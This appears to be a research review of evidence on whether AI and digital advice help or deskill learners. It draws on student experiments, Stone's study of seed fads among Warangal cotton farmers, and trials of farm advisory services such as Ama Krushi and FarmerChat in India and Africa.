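### Students and adults who learned from AI

A randomised trial supports the more hopeful view. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use ordinary ChatGPT, with no special instructions to protect learning. On a short test without AI, the students with access to ChatGPT scored 0.25 standard deviations (6.3 percentage points) higher than the others. A week later, they were 0.27 standard deviations ahead.

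Most of the students who were allowed to use AI didn't use it to avoid the work. While 44% asked it to explain difficult concepts, only 16% had it draft text. As a group, they spent about a tenth less time drafting and more time reading and looking things up. However, Contractor and Reyes also found that these students broke the rules more often during the test, which could have inflated their scores.

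*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,174 Argentine adults outside university were paid to answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. The best performers earned gift cards worth more than 15 hours' work at the minimum wage. AI greatly improved the answers, especially those of people with less education. After the AI was taken away, people who had used it did no worse than the control group, and the less educated among them did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations).

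But the follow-up questions were about the same business problem, so they tested whether people had understood and remembered that case rather than whether they could solve a new one. A person who had pasted the AI's reply without reading it would fail such a test. Consistent with this, Cruces and colleagues found that heavy AI users produced good replies whether or not they put in much effort, but did substantially better in the follow-up only if they had stayed engaged with the task.

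AI can also write useful teaching material. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which maths hints written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17%, compared with about 2% with no help. Gains from hints written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains from ChatGPT's hints.

### Why the results differ

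The usual explanation is that people learn when they ask AI for explanations but not when they ask for answers, and much of the evidence fits. People who asked for hints in Liu's study, people who asked questions in Shen and Tamkin's, and the students in Contractor and Reyes's all did reasonably well. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that AI help improved people's play in a game while they had it but made no reliable difference afterwards. However, people who often reasoned aloud to the AI played better alone afterwards than a group that had never had it.

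In nearly all of these studies, though, people chose how to use the AI, so self-selection could explain the pattern. The Turkish trial is the main exception, because it assigned pupils to a chatbot that gave answers or one that gave hints. Its result supports the usual explanation, but the comparison is complicated because only the chatbot that gave hints had the correct solutions. Using AI less may not solve the problem either. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that reducing people's use of AI was not enough to raise their unaided performance above a control group's.

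The customer-service workers don't fit the explanation. Their assistant gave them ready-made answers, and the workers who copied these most learned the most. This is probably because a well-written reply to an angry customer is an example of the skill, and the customer's response shows whether it worked. The answer to a fraction problem is just a number, so copying it shows a student nothing of the method. If this is right, how much people learn from an advisor depends mainly on whether they can see from the advice how to do the task and then find out whether it worked. A farmer told only to spray on Tuesday would learn very little.

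Experience also matters, but these studies provide less evidence about it than they seem to, because most participants were learning something new. Even the seasoned programmers were beginners with Trio. Those with more than seven years of coding experience also scored lower on average with AI than without it, so general experience did not protect them when learning something new. The fraction experiments come closest to testing an old skill, because adults learned fractions at school. But these experiments measured weaker performance over a few minutes, and Liu and colleagues did not test anyone again later, so the results do not show a lasting loss.

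The most skilled customer-service workers gained little from AI, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly while they used it. Even so, they followed its suggestions more and more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that some had stopped writing better replies themselves when an adequate one was ready to send. An expert's skill could start to fade this way, but the study did not measure whether these workers had become worse at the job without AI.

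*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes calling people deskilled if they make worse decisions without an algorithm than they would have made had they never used it. The Turkish pupils meet that definition, though they lost nothing they had known before. None of the experiments in this section shows a lasting loss of an established skill.

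Longer studies disagree about whether the dip seen in the short experiments would disappear as people got used to AI. The customer-service workers improved over months, but Trattner describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. After the pupils started using AI, their homework marks rose and their closed-book exam marks fell, and they later did worse in entrance exams. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers almost three years of work on a commercial maths platform and also concludes that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them.

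Neither of these studies assigned AI at random, so other changes over the same years could partly explain the results. But they suggest that the harm to pupils doesn't simply wear off. How pupils and customer-service workers use AI probably matters more than how long they have it. A pupil can hand in homework without understanding it, while a customer-service worker has to carry on the conversation when the customer replies.

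None of these studies tested people who would lose a large part of their income if they decided badly. Liu's participants received the same pay whatever they did. The Turkish pupils had grades at stake, the Argentines a gift card, and the customer-service workers their jobs, though a single slow chat would have done the workers little harm. Higher stakes could make people try harder without AI, but could also push them towards the safest-looking answer.

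The closest experiment is one by Otis and colleagues, summarised by Cruces and colleagues, on small-business owners in Kenya. AI business advice made no significant difference to average revenues and profits, but owners who had been doing well gained from it and those who had been doing badly lost. The experiment measured business results while owners had access to the advice, so it doesn't show how well they could decide without it. If the same pattern holds on farms, the farmers with the fewest resources may be the ones AI advice serves worst.

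## Cotton farmers in Warangal who could not learn from their own fields

The customer-service workers could learn from their assistant because a customer's reply soon showed whether a suggestion had worked. Cotton farmers in Warangal, a district of Andhra Pradesh in southern India, had much poorer feedback in the early 2000s. The anthropologist Stone (2007) argued in *Agricultural Deskilling and the Spread of Genetically Modified Cotton in Warangal* that they could learn almost nothing from their harvests about the seed they were planting. They had no AI advisor, but their case shows how a whole community can lose the ability to judge an expensive purchase it makes every year.

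### How copying comes loose from evidence

Stone's argument starts from the difference between environmental learning (from results) and social learning (from other people). People tend to copy those with prestige and whatever most of their neighbours are doing. This is usually sensible, because a farmer who plants what the neighbours plant is assuming that at least one of them had a reason, and that assumption is normally correct.

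Stone took the distinction from theorists of cultural evolution, who expect people to copy more when their own trials are costly or inaccurate. But if everyone's trials are costly and inaccurate, there are few results to pass on, and farmers copy people who were themselves copying. Stone calls this breakdown agricultural deskilling, using "deskilling" more broadly than usual to mean the interruption of an ongoing learning process.

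He names three things that can interrupt it. A technology may be inconsistent, giving different results in different fields or years. It may be unrecognisable, so farmers don't know what they are using. Or it may change too quickly for anyone to learn how it behaves.

Warangal's cotton seed had all three problems. Nearly all of it was hybrid, and seed saved from hybrids usually yields less, so farmers bought new packets each year. Stone surveyed 37 shops in Warangal City and counted 125 brands sold between 2003 and 2005. Only 24 of the 78 brands on sale in 2005 had also been on sale in 2003.

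The name on a seed packet was a poor guide to what was inside. According to a local expert, a popular seed called Bunny was identical to four others on the market. Companies also renamed seeds that had fallen out of favour and sold them as new, and packets of a single brand could contain different seeds. The government inspector visited fewer than half of the city's seed shops and did not test whether the seed matched its label.

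Insects, rain and irrigation then blurred the results. In 2003 the average yield across 341 plantings was 7.9 quintals per acre (a quintal is 100 kg), and the standard deviation within a brand was typically about 3. Suppose a village wanted an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one quintal between two brands. The number of plots it would need of each is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 3^2}{1^2} \approx 141$$

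The typical household grew two acres of cotton. Plots side by side on one farm would vary less than plots on different farms, so a farmer would need fewer of them to compare seeds, and neighbours could pool their results. But pooled results help only if packets with the same name contain the same seed and shops still sell that seed the next year.

### A new favourite every year

Stone and his assistants surveyed cotton-growing households in up to nine villages. Favourites came and went within a season or two:

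| Village | Earlier favourite | Favourite in 2004 | The 2004 favourite in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gudeppad | Brahma and Ganesh (2003) | Chitra | Almost gone |
| Kalleda | Brahma (2003) | Gemini | Almost gone |
| Ravuru | Brahma (2002) | Bunny | Overtaken by Vikas |
| Tekumatla | Dassera (2003) | JK Durga | Down from almost 40% of choices to 4% |

Some of the village samples were small (Kalleda's had 34 households in 2004 and 27 in 2005), but chance could hardly produce swings this large in so many places. Differences in soil don't explain them either. Kalleda and Ravuru are within 4 km of each other and have very similar soils, yet the Gemini fad never reached Ravuru. Ganesh had the highest average yield in Gudeppad in 2003, but its popularity fell sharply the next year, so farmers weren't simply following the best harvest.

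Farmers also rarely tested a seed on a small scale. In 2003, 59% of their seed choices were brands they had never planted before. About 70% of the households trying a new seed planted it on all of their cotton land, and only about 15% planted it on half or less. By comparison, when hybrid maize reached Iowa, farmers typically tried it on 30% of their maize land. In a later survey, 45% of the Warangal farmers said they did not know how much water their main cotton seed needed.

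The Chitra fad began when a seed company gave a free box of Chitra to a respected Gudeppad farmer, whom Stone calls Nagaraju, and brought other farmers to see the crop. Of the 25 Chitra growers who gave a main reason for choosing it the next year, 16 named him. His Chitra had yielded about 15 quintals per acre, but three of his other four brands had yielded about 14, a difference too small for visitors to see from the edge of the field.

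Gemini cotton spread in Kalleda partly because a shopkeeper from an influential local family recommended it. He was its main distributor in Warangal and earned a high margin on it. Only two of the 12 Gemini growers Stone interviewed mentioned having seen the crop themselves.

Farmers in Saireddipally, where most people came from prosperous, better-educated families that had moved from the coast, changed seeds more gradually than farmers in the other villages. Four of the 14 households there that tried a new seed planted it on half their cotton land or less, about twice the overall rate. This is weak evidence because there were so few households, but it suggests that the market did not make testing impossible.

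### The rush to Bt cotton

In 2002 India approved Bt cotton, which carries a gene from a soil bacterium that makes the plant poisonous to bollworms, the caterpillars that were ruining the crop. *New technologies coming too fast for Indian farmers in key cotton-growing area*, a Washington University in St. Louis press release about the study, reports that Bt seed rose from 12% of the market in 2003 to 62% in 2005. The study's article gives 1% for 2003, 20% for 2004 and 62% for 2005. The 1% figure is more likely to be right, because *Field versus Farm in Warangal* (Stone, 2010) reports only five Bt purchases among 243 in four villages in 2003.

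Monsanto, which developed the gene, took the rise as proof that farmers had tried the seed on small plots and found that it worked. Stone thought it was another fad, larger than earlier ones only because the villages had all picked the same seed at once. One Bt brand, RCH-2-Bt, made up 45% of seed choices in his 2005 survey, although it cost four times as much as ordinary seed. Several farmers told him they had bought it because others seemed to be buying it.

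### What the critics said

The journal printed ten comments with the article. The most damaging was from Ronald Herring, a political scientist, who objected that Stone never showed that Warangal's farmers had been better at choosing cotton seed in the past. Indian cotton yields had been among the lowest in the world, so the old skills may not have been worth much. Stone conceded that nobody had studied seed choice before the hybrids came, but replied that the older cottons had at least been more predictable.

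Herring is right about the missing baseline. Most local farmers took up commercial hybrid cotton only in the 1990s, so many of them probably never acquired the skill in the first place. This does not undermine Stone's claim that something was blocking them from learning. He writes that the same farmers relied more on evidence from the field when choosing rice seed, which was mostly non-hybrid and rarely advertised. He mentions this only in passing, and a proper comparison of the two crops would have made his case much stronger.

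Two other critics suggested the farmers were behaving sensibly. Pierre-Benoit Joly thought the seeds might differ so little that the choice hardly mattered. David Cleveland suggested that farmers were copying prosperous neighbours who experimented more. Stone answered that some seeds bore cotton for five months and others for eight, and that a disease in 2004 had badly damaged some brands and spared others. He added that the larger landowners planted more unfamiliar seed but did not test it more carefully.

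His answer to Cleveland is convincing. The yield data can't settle much on Joly's point, because different villages grew different brands. The Ganesh brand, for example, averaged 10.1 quintals per acre, but only farmers in Gudeppad grew it, and yields there were generally high. A researcher with data on 341 plantings can't rank the seeds, so a farmer with two acres has little chance of doing so.

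The anthropologist David Mosse disliked the word "fad". He argued that farmers don't separate their agricultural reasons for buying a seed from social ones, such as loyalty to a relative, a trader or a patron. This may explain why a farmer buys a seed from a particular shop, but not why a whole village drops that seed a year later.

Robert Tripp, who had worked with Stone on the surveys, doubted that trials by individual farmers were the solution. Many households had no land to spare, and the smallest packet of Bt seed cost $38. He wanted farmers' organisations or universities to run the trials and report the results as simple rules, such as which seeds do badly on sandy soil.

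Herring also asked why farmers in Gujarat, in western India, seemed so much more capable with the same gene. Stone attributed the difference to the seed supply, because Gujarati farmers bred many of their own Bt seeds, often illegally, and could buy seed loose in small amounts. Esha Shah, who had done fieldwork there, reported that seed growers had tried several parent plants over three or four seasons before settling on one. This is good evidence that genetic modification doesn't in itself stop farmers learning. But the experimenters Shah described were powerful landowners who relied on cheap labour, including girls of 10 to 14, so poorer farmers might not have been able to do the same.

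### Farmers can copy one another and still choose well

The higher yields reported for Bt cotton don't necessarily show that farmers were wise to rush to buy it, because early buyers tended to be better farmers. *Are there Benefits from the Cultivation of Bt Cotton?* reviews farm surveys that found yields 29% to 65% higher than with other cotton. But in one study that Stone cites, early buyers harvested 29% to 43% more than other farmers even from their ordinary seed.

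To avoid this bias, Stone compared four villages in 2003, when almost nobody there planted Bt cotton, with the same villages in 2007, when almost everyone did. These yields are in quintals per hectare:

| Village | 2003, ordinary seed | 2007, Bt seed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gudeppad | 22.8 | 30.4 | +34% |
| Kalleda | 11.1 | 17.2 | +55% |
| Ravuru | 11.4 | 18.3 | +60% |
| Saireddipally | 24.8 | 22.4 | −10%* |
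| All four | 19.7 | 23.3 | +18% |

*Not statistically significant.

The overall 18% rise in yields is probably an underestimate, because Gudeppad, where yields were high, supplied 61% of the figures for 2003 but only 33% of those for 2007. With the same mix of villages in both years, the rise would be 25% to 31%, depending on which year's mix is used. Insecticide spraying fell in every village, by 55% overall.

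A comparison of two years can't separate the effect of the new gene from everything else that changed. Stone and the entomologist K. R. Kranthi later analysed 20 years of Indian cotton data and credited the long-term gains to changes in insecticides and fertiliser, not to Bt seed, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Long-term analysis shows GM cotton no match for insects in India*. Stone's own account, *A Long-term Analysis of a Controversial GMO Crop*, notes that yields rose sharply in 2003–2004. Bt seed covered only about 1% of India's cotton in 2003, so it can't explain much of the start of that rise unless the illegal seed in Gujarat made a large difference. One bollworm species has since become resistant to the Bt toxins.

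Bt cotton probably helped Warangal's farmers for some years, but that is weak evidence that they could judge it, because people who copy one another can land on a good seed as well as a bad one. Their later choices are more informative. The craze for RCH-2-Bt ended, and in 2008, 88% of the households buying cotton seed bought another Bt brand, Mallika. In a small survey of two villages the following year, its share was down to 49%. Neither farmers nor shopkeepers could tell Stone why RCH-2-Bt had lost favour. By then India had 281 Bt hybrids using four versions of the technology, and nobody he interviewed in the district knew there were four.

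### Why a farm is not a factory

The best-known account of deskilling is about factories. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that employers reserve planning for managers and give the rest of the work to machines and less-skilled workers, who are cheaper and easier to control than the craftsmen they replace. The historian Deborah Fitzgerald later applied the idea to American farmers who switched to hybrid maize in the 1930s. At the time, one seed company told its customers not to worry about which strain to order because it would choose for them.

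Stone thinks the loss of skill in farming differs from that in factories in three ways. A factory can take away a fixed set of skills, but farming changes so often that farmers have to keep learning. They also do much of that learning together, by watching and discussing each other's crops. Most importantly, farmers still need the skill they have lost. A slaughterhouse worker can do the job without being able to tell one cut of beef from another, because someone has organised the work so that the knowledge isn't needed. But a cotton farmer who can't tell seeds apart still has to buy some, and bears the loss if they fail.

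American maize farmers were in a better position than the cotton farmers in Warangal. They gave up breeding their own seed, but the seeds they bought were fairly consistent and easy to recognise, so they could still choose among them. Losing a skill to a supplier does much less harm when the farmer can still judge whether the supplier is any good. Stone (2022) points out in *Surveillance agriculture and peasant autonomy* that American maize farmers also have economic safety nets.

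### Would an AI advisor make learning easier or harder?

The farmers in Warangal didn't leave the choice of seed to AI, so the case can't show that AI advice causes deskilling. But Stone's three obstacles are useful for checking whether farmers could learn from the results of following an advisor's recommendations.

Frequent model updates would create almost exactly the same problem of rapid change. A cotton farmer sees one harvest a year, and a company can replace the model behind its app several times between harvests. If the app keeps its name, the change is harder to recognise, as when a packet holds different seed under the old label. A farmer who trusts the app because it was right last year may then be relying on a different model. Two apps with different names might also run on the same model.

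Advice given without reasons is a milder problem than seed that farmers can't identify by looking at it, because they can write down exactly what an advisor recommends and compare it with the harvest. But without the reasons, it is hard to know whether the same advice would suit a drier year or a different field. Stone worries that opaque algorithms could interfere with farmers' experiments, and describes a project in Mexico that recommends maize seed using criteria farmers can't see.

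Personalised answers would make results harder to compare. If two neighbours receive different advice and one gets a better crop, the cause could be the advice or the field. Stone adds that nobody can copy a neighbour's individual advice without subscribing to the service, and that companies would probably recruit the most successful farmers first, which would remove the people others learn from. He has no data on this and calls his argument speculative. Personal advice could also be an improvement, since the farmers who copied Nagaraju had different land from his and might have been better served by recommendations for their own fields.

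An advisor could help most with identifying products and interpreting noisy results. With good records, it could warn a farmer that two brands are the same hybrid or that a "new" seed is an old one renamed. It could combine results from hundreds of harvests, which no household can do, and suggest planting half the land with a familiar seed for comparison. In an experiment with Indonesian seaweed farmers, a summary of their own trial results helped them see what they had missed.

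All of this depends on someone having collected reliable data. An advisor can't detect that a packet contains the wrong seed, and it can't learn the answer from experts who don't know it. When one commentator suggested using information technology, Stone asked whether anyone in Hyderabad, the state capital, knew how to farm successfully in Warangal's conditions.

It also depends on who pays for the advice. Stone's *Towards a General Theory of Agricultural Knowledge Production* (2016) added a third kind of learning to his theory, didactic learning, in which outsiders such as governments, charities and seed companies instruct farmers for their own reasons. The shopkeeper who recommended Gemini had such a reason, but his customers at least knew he was selling it, whereas farmers may not know who profits from an app's recommendation.

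## Farm advice by phone and chatbot in India and Africa

Kalleda's shopkeeper was a fairly typical adviser. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most rice farmers in Odisha, a state on India's east coast, got their information mainly from other farmers and from the dealers who sold them seed and chemicals. The state also employed about 4,900 extension workers to advise farmers, but each had more than 1,600 to serve.

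Farmers have few other sources of advice. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) reports that government workers reach about 10% of India's farm households, and are 22 times more likely to reach a large farmer than one with less than a hectare. Kenya has roughly one public officer for every 5,000 farmers. In 2019, about 42% of Indian farm households got technical advice from any source during the main season.

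Phones make advice much cheaper. Krishna (2026), in *From agents to algorithms*, estimates that conventional extension costs $30 per farmer, earlier digital services $3 and AI $0.30. Krishna also counts more than 60 AI tools in use or on trial across India and sub-Saharan Africa. These services could teach farmers things they had no other way of learning, or get them used to asking instead of working things out themselves.

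### From recorded calls to chatbots

The simplest services play recorded messages. Ama Krushi, which the nonprofit Precision Development built with Odisha's government, phones farmers about once a week with advice for the current stage of the season. Its message about sowing, for example, goes out only after enough rain has fallen. Farmers can also call a free hotline and record a question, and a local agronomist records a reply. If many farmers in an area ask about the same pest, the service sends advice about it to everyone there. People write and record all of this advice, so Ama Krushi is not an AI advisor.

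Chatbots answer immediately, and many of them accept speech. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, describe five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, developed with money from the Gates Foundation. They give the example of a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who phones to ask in Swahili when she should plant:

1. Speech-recognition software turns her question into text, and translation software puts it into English.
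2. The system identifies the question as one about beans that depends on the weather, and fetches a forecast.
3. It searches a library of farming documents for planting advice and calendars.
4. A language model writes an answer based on the forecast and the documents.
5. The software translates the answer into Swahili and reads it out, five to eight seconds after she asked.

The third step, called retrieval, lets the people who run the service control what the answers are based on. The answers are only as good as the documents in the library, though, and Collis and colleagues found that collecting, checking and updating these took a lot of work. Mistakes can also enter at other steps. For example, if the software mishears the name of a crop, the farmer may get advice that is correct for a different crop.

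FarmerChat, one of the five services, works in much the same way. It can draw on documents, crop tables and videos, according to *Farmer.Chat* (2024). Farmers can type a question, speak it or send a photograph of a diseased leaf. Other services need only a basic phone. GSMA's *Cultivating Climate Resilience for Farmers through Digital Technology* (2025) describes an AI hotline, run by the company Crop2Cash, that launched in Yoruba, Hausa and English. More than 12,000 farmers have used it, and the average call lasts 18 minutes.

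Usage figures for farmers' chatbots can be misleading, because some of these chatbots don't give farming advice. India's Kisan e-Mitra has handled more than 8.2 million queries, but they were about government payments, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*

### Recorded calls to rice farmers in Odisha

Cole and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, recruiting 13,675 rice farmers and offering Ama Krushi to a randomly chosen half. The main results come from a smaller group of 5,204, whom they tried to survey after the 2021 and 2022 seasons. About 80% of this group answered at least one survey. For farmers outside this group, the researchers had only satellite images of their fields.

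After the first season, farmers with the service scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on questions about farming practices. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average farmer from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Farmers with the service also used slightly more of the recommended practices.

Over the two seasons, their yields were 1.7% higher and their harvests 4.1% higher. A harvest is the yield multiplied by the area planted, so the gap between the two figures suggests that farmers with the service also planted more land:

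$$\frac{1.041}{1.017} \approx 1.024$$

This is an increase of roughly 2.4%. The average change in area was not statistically significant, but among farmers who had started with below-average yields, extra land could explain about 60% of the larger harvest. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from planting more land with rice rather than from better farming.

The effects seemed to depend on the weather. For each of four events, the table compares farmers in the areas hit who had the service with those who did not.

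| Event | Share of farmers affected | Difference with the service |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, 2021 | 30% | Harvest 9.4% higher |
| Cyclone at harvest time, 2021 | 46% | Small gains, not statistically significant |
| River flood, 2022 | 17% | Close to none |
| Too little rain, 2022 | 33% | Severe crop loss 21% less likely |

Severe crop loss means losing more than half the rice. The 21% reduction is relative, and amounts to 5.8 percentage points. It remained highly significant after Cole and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, while the result for heavy rain only just passed a looser test. They had not designed the trial to compare types of weather, so these results need confirming. They are plausible, though, because the service can advise a farmer to drain a field or reapply fertiliser after a downpour. It had no warning of the flood, and there may have been little a farmer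 could do about it anyway.

Farmers reported their own harvests, and those who had received free advice may have wanted to sound successful. The satellite images, a partial check on these reports, showed a gain in the first year and none in the second, perhaps because the farmers had changed which parts of their land they planted. The effect on profits is also unclear, with a range from a loss of about $20 per farmer to a gain of about $29. Two of the four researchers worked for Precision Development, and a third sat on its board without pay.

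The knowledge test is the most useful result for assessing skill loss. Interviewers asked the questions face to face, so farmers had to answer from memory. The advice raised scores slightly, which is mild evidence against deskilling. But the questions covered practices that an agronomist had chosen as important, and a farmer could do well by remembering the messages without being able to judge new advice. Cole and colleagues did not repeat the test in the second year.

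The result may not carry over to chatbots. The average farmer listened to Ama Krushi for 27 minutes in the first season, and only 4% of those with the service asked it a question. Recordings can hardly replace a farmer's judgement in that time. A single call to the Crop2Cash hotline lasts two-thirds as long, and the caller can describe a particular problem and ask what to do.

In an earlier trial of a similar service, Cole and Fernando (2018) found that cotton farmers in Gujarat, India, consistently adopted the inputs the service recommended, but found no systematic gains in yield or profit. Either the advice was not worth much or the gains were too small for the trial to detect.

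### Agents, apps or both in Uttar Pradesh

Mishra, Roopa and Bhatt (2026), in *Phygital extension drives climate-resilient smallholder transitions*, tested whether farmers do better with a human adviser, an app, or both. They randomly divided 160 villages in Uttar Pradesh, northern India, into four equal groups. In the first group, trained local agents presented digital material and gave demonstrations. Farmers in the second used an app alone, those in the third had both the app and an agent, and those in the fourth had neither. The first three groups received the same advice on practices that protect the soil. The researchers surveyed 1,760 households in 2023 and nearly all of them again in 2025.

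The app, with or without an agent, did better than the agent-led approach. In the two groups with the app, the share of households digging drainage ditches rose 40 to 49 percentage points more than in the villages with no service. The share mulching rose 19 to 23 points more, and the share rotating crops rose 6 to 9 points more.

The figure for ditches is hard to believe. Only 45% of households in the app-only group owned a smartphone at the start. For the app to raise ditch use by at least 40 percentage points, almost all of them would have had to start using ditches, unless many other households bought phones or copied their neighbours. Farmers reported their own practices, so some may have said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear. The paper's summary also contradicts its results by listing drainage ditches and crop rotation among the practices that showed little additional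 improvement.

The trial did measure whether farmers could correctly identify each practice without the app. Awareness rose, but a farmer can recognise a mulched field without knowing when mulch is a bad idea.

Mishra and colleagues found that many households had only one smartphone, and that schoolchildren often operated it because older farmers could not. Many women relied on male relatives to see the advice. In those homes, the person who asks the app may not be the one who decides what to plant, so it is unclear who was learning and whose skill a test should measure.

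### What Kenyan users say about FarmerChat

FarmerChat is the best documented of the AI services. Digital Green, the nonprofit behind it, began in 2008 by helping farmers share advice on video. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reports more than a million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil. The service keeps costs down by using small OpenAI models, such as GPT-4o mini, adapted for farming.

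60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) presents phone interviews with 450 Kenyan users. The survey firm carried out the study for Digital Green, presumably as paid work, and Digital Green supplied the list of users. The results are glowing:

- 70% had applied advice from the app in the previous 30 days.
- 82% of those asked found the advice very trustworthy.
- 96% said their way of farming had improved.
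- 78% said the app had given them a much better season.

The survey had no comparison group, and only 19% of the people contacted took part. Satisfied users were probably more willing than others to do a 40-minute phone interview about the app. About half of those interviewed had been to university or a polytechnic, so they were not typical smallholders.

Farmers also can't easily tell how much an app has helped them. The effects of rain and pests would hide a gain as small as the one in Odisha, so a farmer who has a good season with a new app may give it too much credit.

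In a more informative part of the survey, 60 Decibels compared what farmers did with what the app had advised. Digital Green supplied each farmer's last three questions and the app's answers. Interviewers reminded farmers of the questions but not the answers, then asked what they had done. Two-thirds of the farmers said they had acted on an answer. Among those whose actions 60 Decibels compared with the advice, 39% had followed it completely, 41% partly and 20% not at all.

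Comparing farmers' actions with the advice they received is much better than asking them whether they find an app useful, but it measures compliance rather than skill. It counts a farmer who rejects a dangerous recommendation as failing to follow advice, and one who carries it out perfectly as a complete match. The comparison would be far more useful for studying skill if an agronomist had also marked which answers were wrong.

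### Trials still under way

Better evidence should come from two randomised trials of FarmerChat, but neither had published results by early December 2026. The first, registered as *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate et al., 2025), covers 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. In half of them, the researchers help farmers install the app and show them how to ask it questions. Half of the villages with the app, and half of those without it, also get a video featuring a local farmer, intended to raise people's aspirations and encourage new ways of thinking. The trial runs until March 2027, and its main outcomes include farmers' knowledge and decision-making ability.

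The second, described in *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate et al., 2026), covers 317 kebeles, Ethiopia's smallest administrative areas, and runs until January 2028. Extension workers in one group of kebeles learn to use FarmerChat. In another group they also introduce it to farmers, and in a third they do neither. The outcomes include farmers' knowledge, confidence and productivity.

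The Ethiopian trial may be too small to settle whether the app raises farm revenue. With about 2,600 households, it can reliably detect only increases of about 21% or more, so it would probably miss an improvement as small as the one in Odisha. A finding of no significant effect on revenue would therefore not show that the app is useless.

Both trials involve the International Food Policy Research Institute, a long-standing partner of Digital Green. The institute is also observing how farmers in India and Kenya use FarmerChat. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*, published before the official results, reports an early observation that farmers trust the app considerably more when its advice agrees with their own experience. This suggests that they check advice against what they already know, which is a sensible way to catch mistakes. Such checking works less well for an unfamiliar pest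 or chemical, and it could also lead a farmer to reject correct advice that is new to them.

*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes a planned trial of four ways of presenting chatbot advice to 1,680 maize-growing households in northern Nigeria. Some farmers will get a single recommendation about fertiliser, while others will also learn how much their returns could vary. The researchers will measure how well farmers understand risk. Because all four groups will have the chatbot, the trial can show which kind of advice farmers learn more from, but not whether they would have learned more without the chatbot's advice. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a Kenyan pilot, running until January 2027, in which farmers and local suppliers share a chatbot on WhatsApp.

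### What nobody has measured

Knowledge is the only unassisted ability that any of the main studies tests or lists as an outcome.

| Study | People | Unassisted knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Odisha, recorded calls | 5,204 farmers surveyed | Tested after one season |
| Uttar Pradesh, agents and app | 1,760 households | Tested whether farmers could identify practices |
| Kenya, survey of FarmerChat users | 450 farmers | Not tested |
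| Kenya, FarmerChat trial | About 3,000 planned | Planned |
| Ethiopia, FarmerChat trial | About 2,600 households planned | Planned |
| Nigeria, chatbot trial | 1,680 households planned | Understanding of risk planned |

None of the finished studies measured whether farmers notice bad advice or how they manage when the service is taken away. The trials under way list neither as an outcome, although the Kenyan measure of decision-making could come close, depending on what the researchers ask. So nobody yet knows whether farmers who use these services become worse at farming without them.

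A farmer in China lost 25 acres of crops after following bad advice from a chatbot he had learned to trust, according to TechSpot's *Farmer trusted AI after it gave good advice* (2026). In the Kenyan survey, only eight of the 450 users complained of inaccurate information. A satisfaction survey can't show whether FarmerChat is rarely wrong or its users rarely notice, because farmers who don't notice an error won't complain about it.

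Researchers could test this without endangering anyone's crop. An interviewer could read out several recommendations, some of them wrong, ask the farmer which ones to follow, and correct the wrong ones before leaving. The same interviewer could describe an unfamiliar problem and ask what the farmer would do without a phone. The Kenyan trial would suit this test because its researchers have already divided the villages at random. To show that farmers had lost a skill, they would also need scores from before the app arrived.

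Such a test would be imperfect but much better than none. What farmers say in an interview is not quite what they do in the field, and a farmer who has just heard several odd recommendations will be unusually suspicious.

### Farmers who only follow instructions

Thomas Daum, an agricultural researcher at the University of Hohenheim in Germany, raised the worry about dependence before today's chatbots existed. In Rural 21's *We need more than apps*, he imagines a Zambian smallholder called Rhoda, whose apps tell her how to feed her cows, which seed to buy and when to plant. He worries first that the advice may be bad, because an app can't easily account for each farm's soil, labour and access to markets. But he thinks that even if the app worked perfectly, farmers who "merely follow commands" would be like factory hands, unable to question advice or resist it when they should.

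Daum accepts that some information makes farmers stronger. Someone who knows the market price of maize can bargain better, and a good weather forecast helps with many decisions. But he objects to an app that guides farmers through the whole season. He wants training and human advisers to continue, so that farmers understand the reasons behind a recommendation.

The Kenyan survey gives his worry some support. One farmer asked FarmerChat how to kill the weeds in a field of Napier grass without harming the grass. The app suggested a type of herbicide and named an example, someone bought a product, and the weeds died. But the farmer could no longer remember the product's name and will presumably have to ask again next time. Another farmer learned that early morning and evening are both good times to spray vegetables, chose the morning, and can use that advice for years without opening the app.

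The survey also found that more users had followed FarmerChat's advice partly than completely. This doesn't show that they were using their own judgement, because a farmer may skip a step after forgetting it or being unable to pay for it. Pethe gives the example of a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm in her maize and recommends a spray she can't afford. She still has to use her own judgement to decide what to do instead.

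*Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension* (High, Singh and Nemes, 2025) raises a second criticism, about how farmers learn from one another. It concludes that FarmerChat improves access and tailors advice to the user, but leans towards individual, one-way communication. The paper argues that FarmerChat should support "double-loop learning", in which people question the assumptions behind a practice as well as correct their mistakes in carrying it out. A farmer whose maize keeps failing might then ask whether to grow maize at all, instead of asking only about fertiliser.

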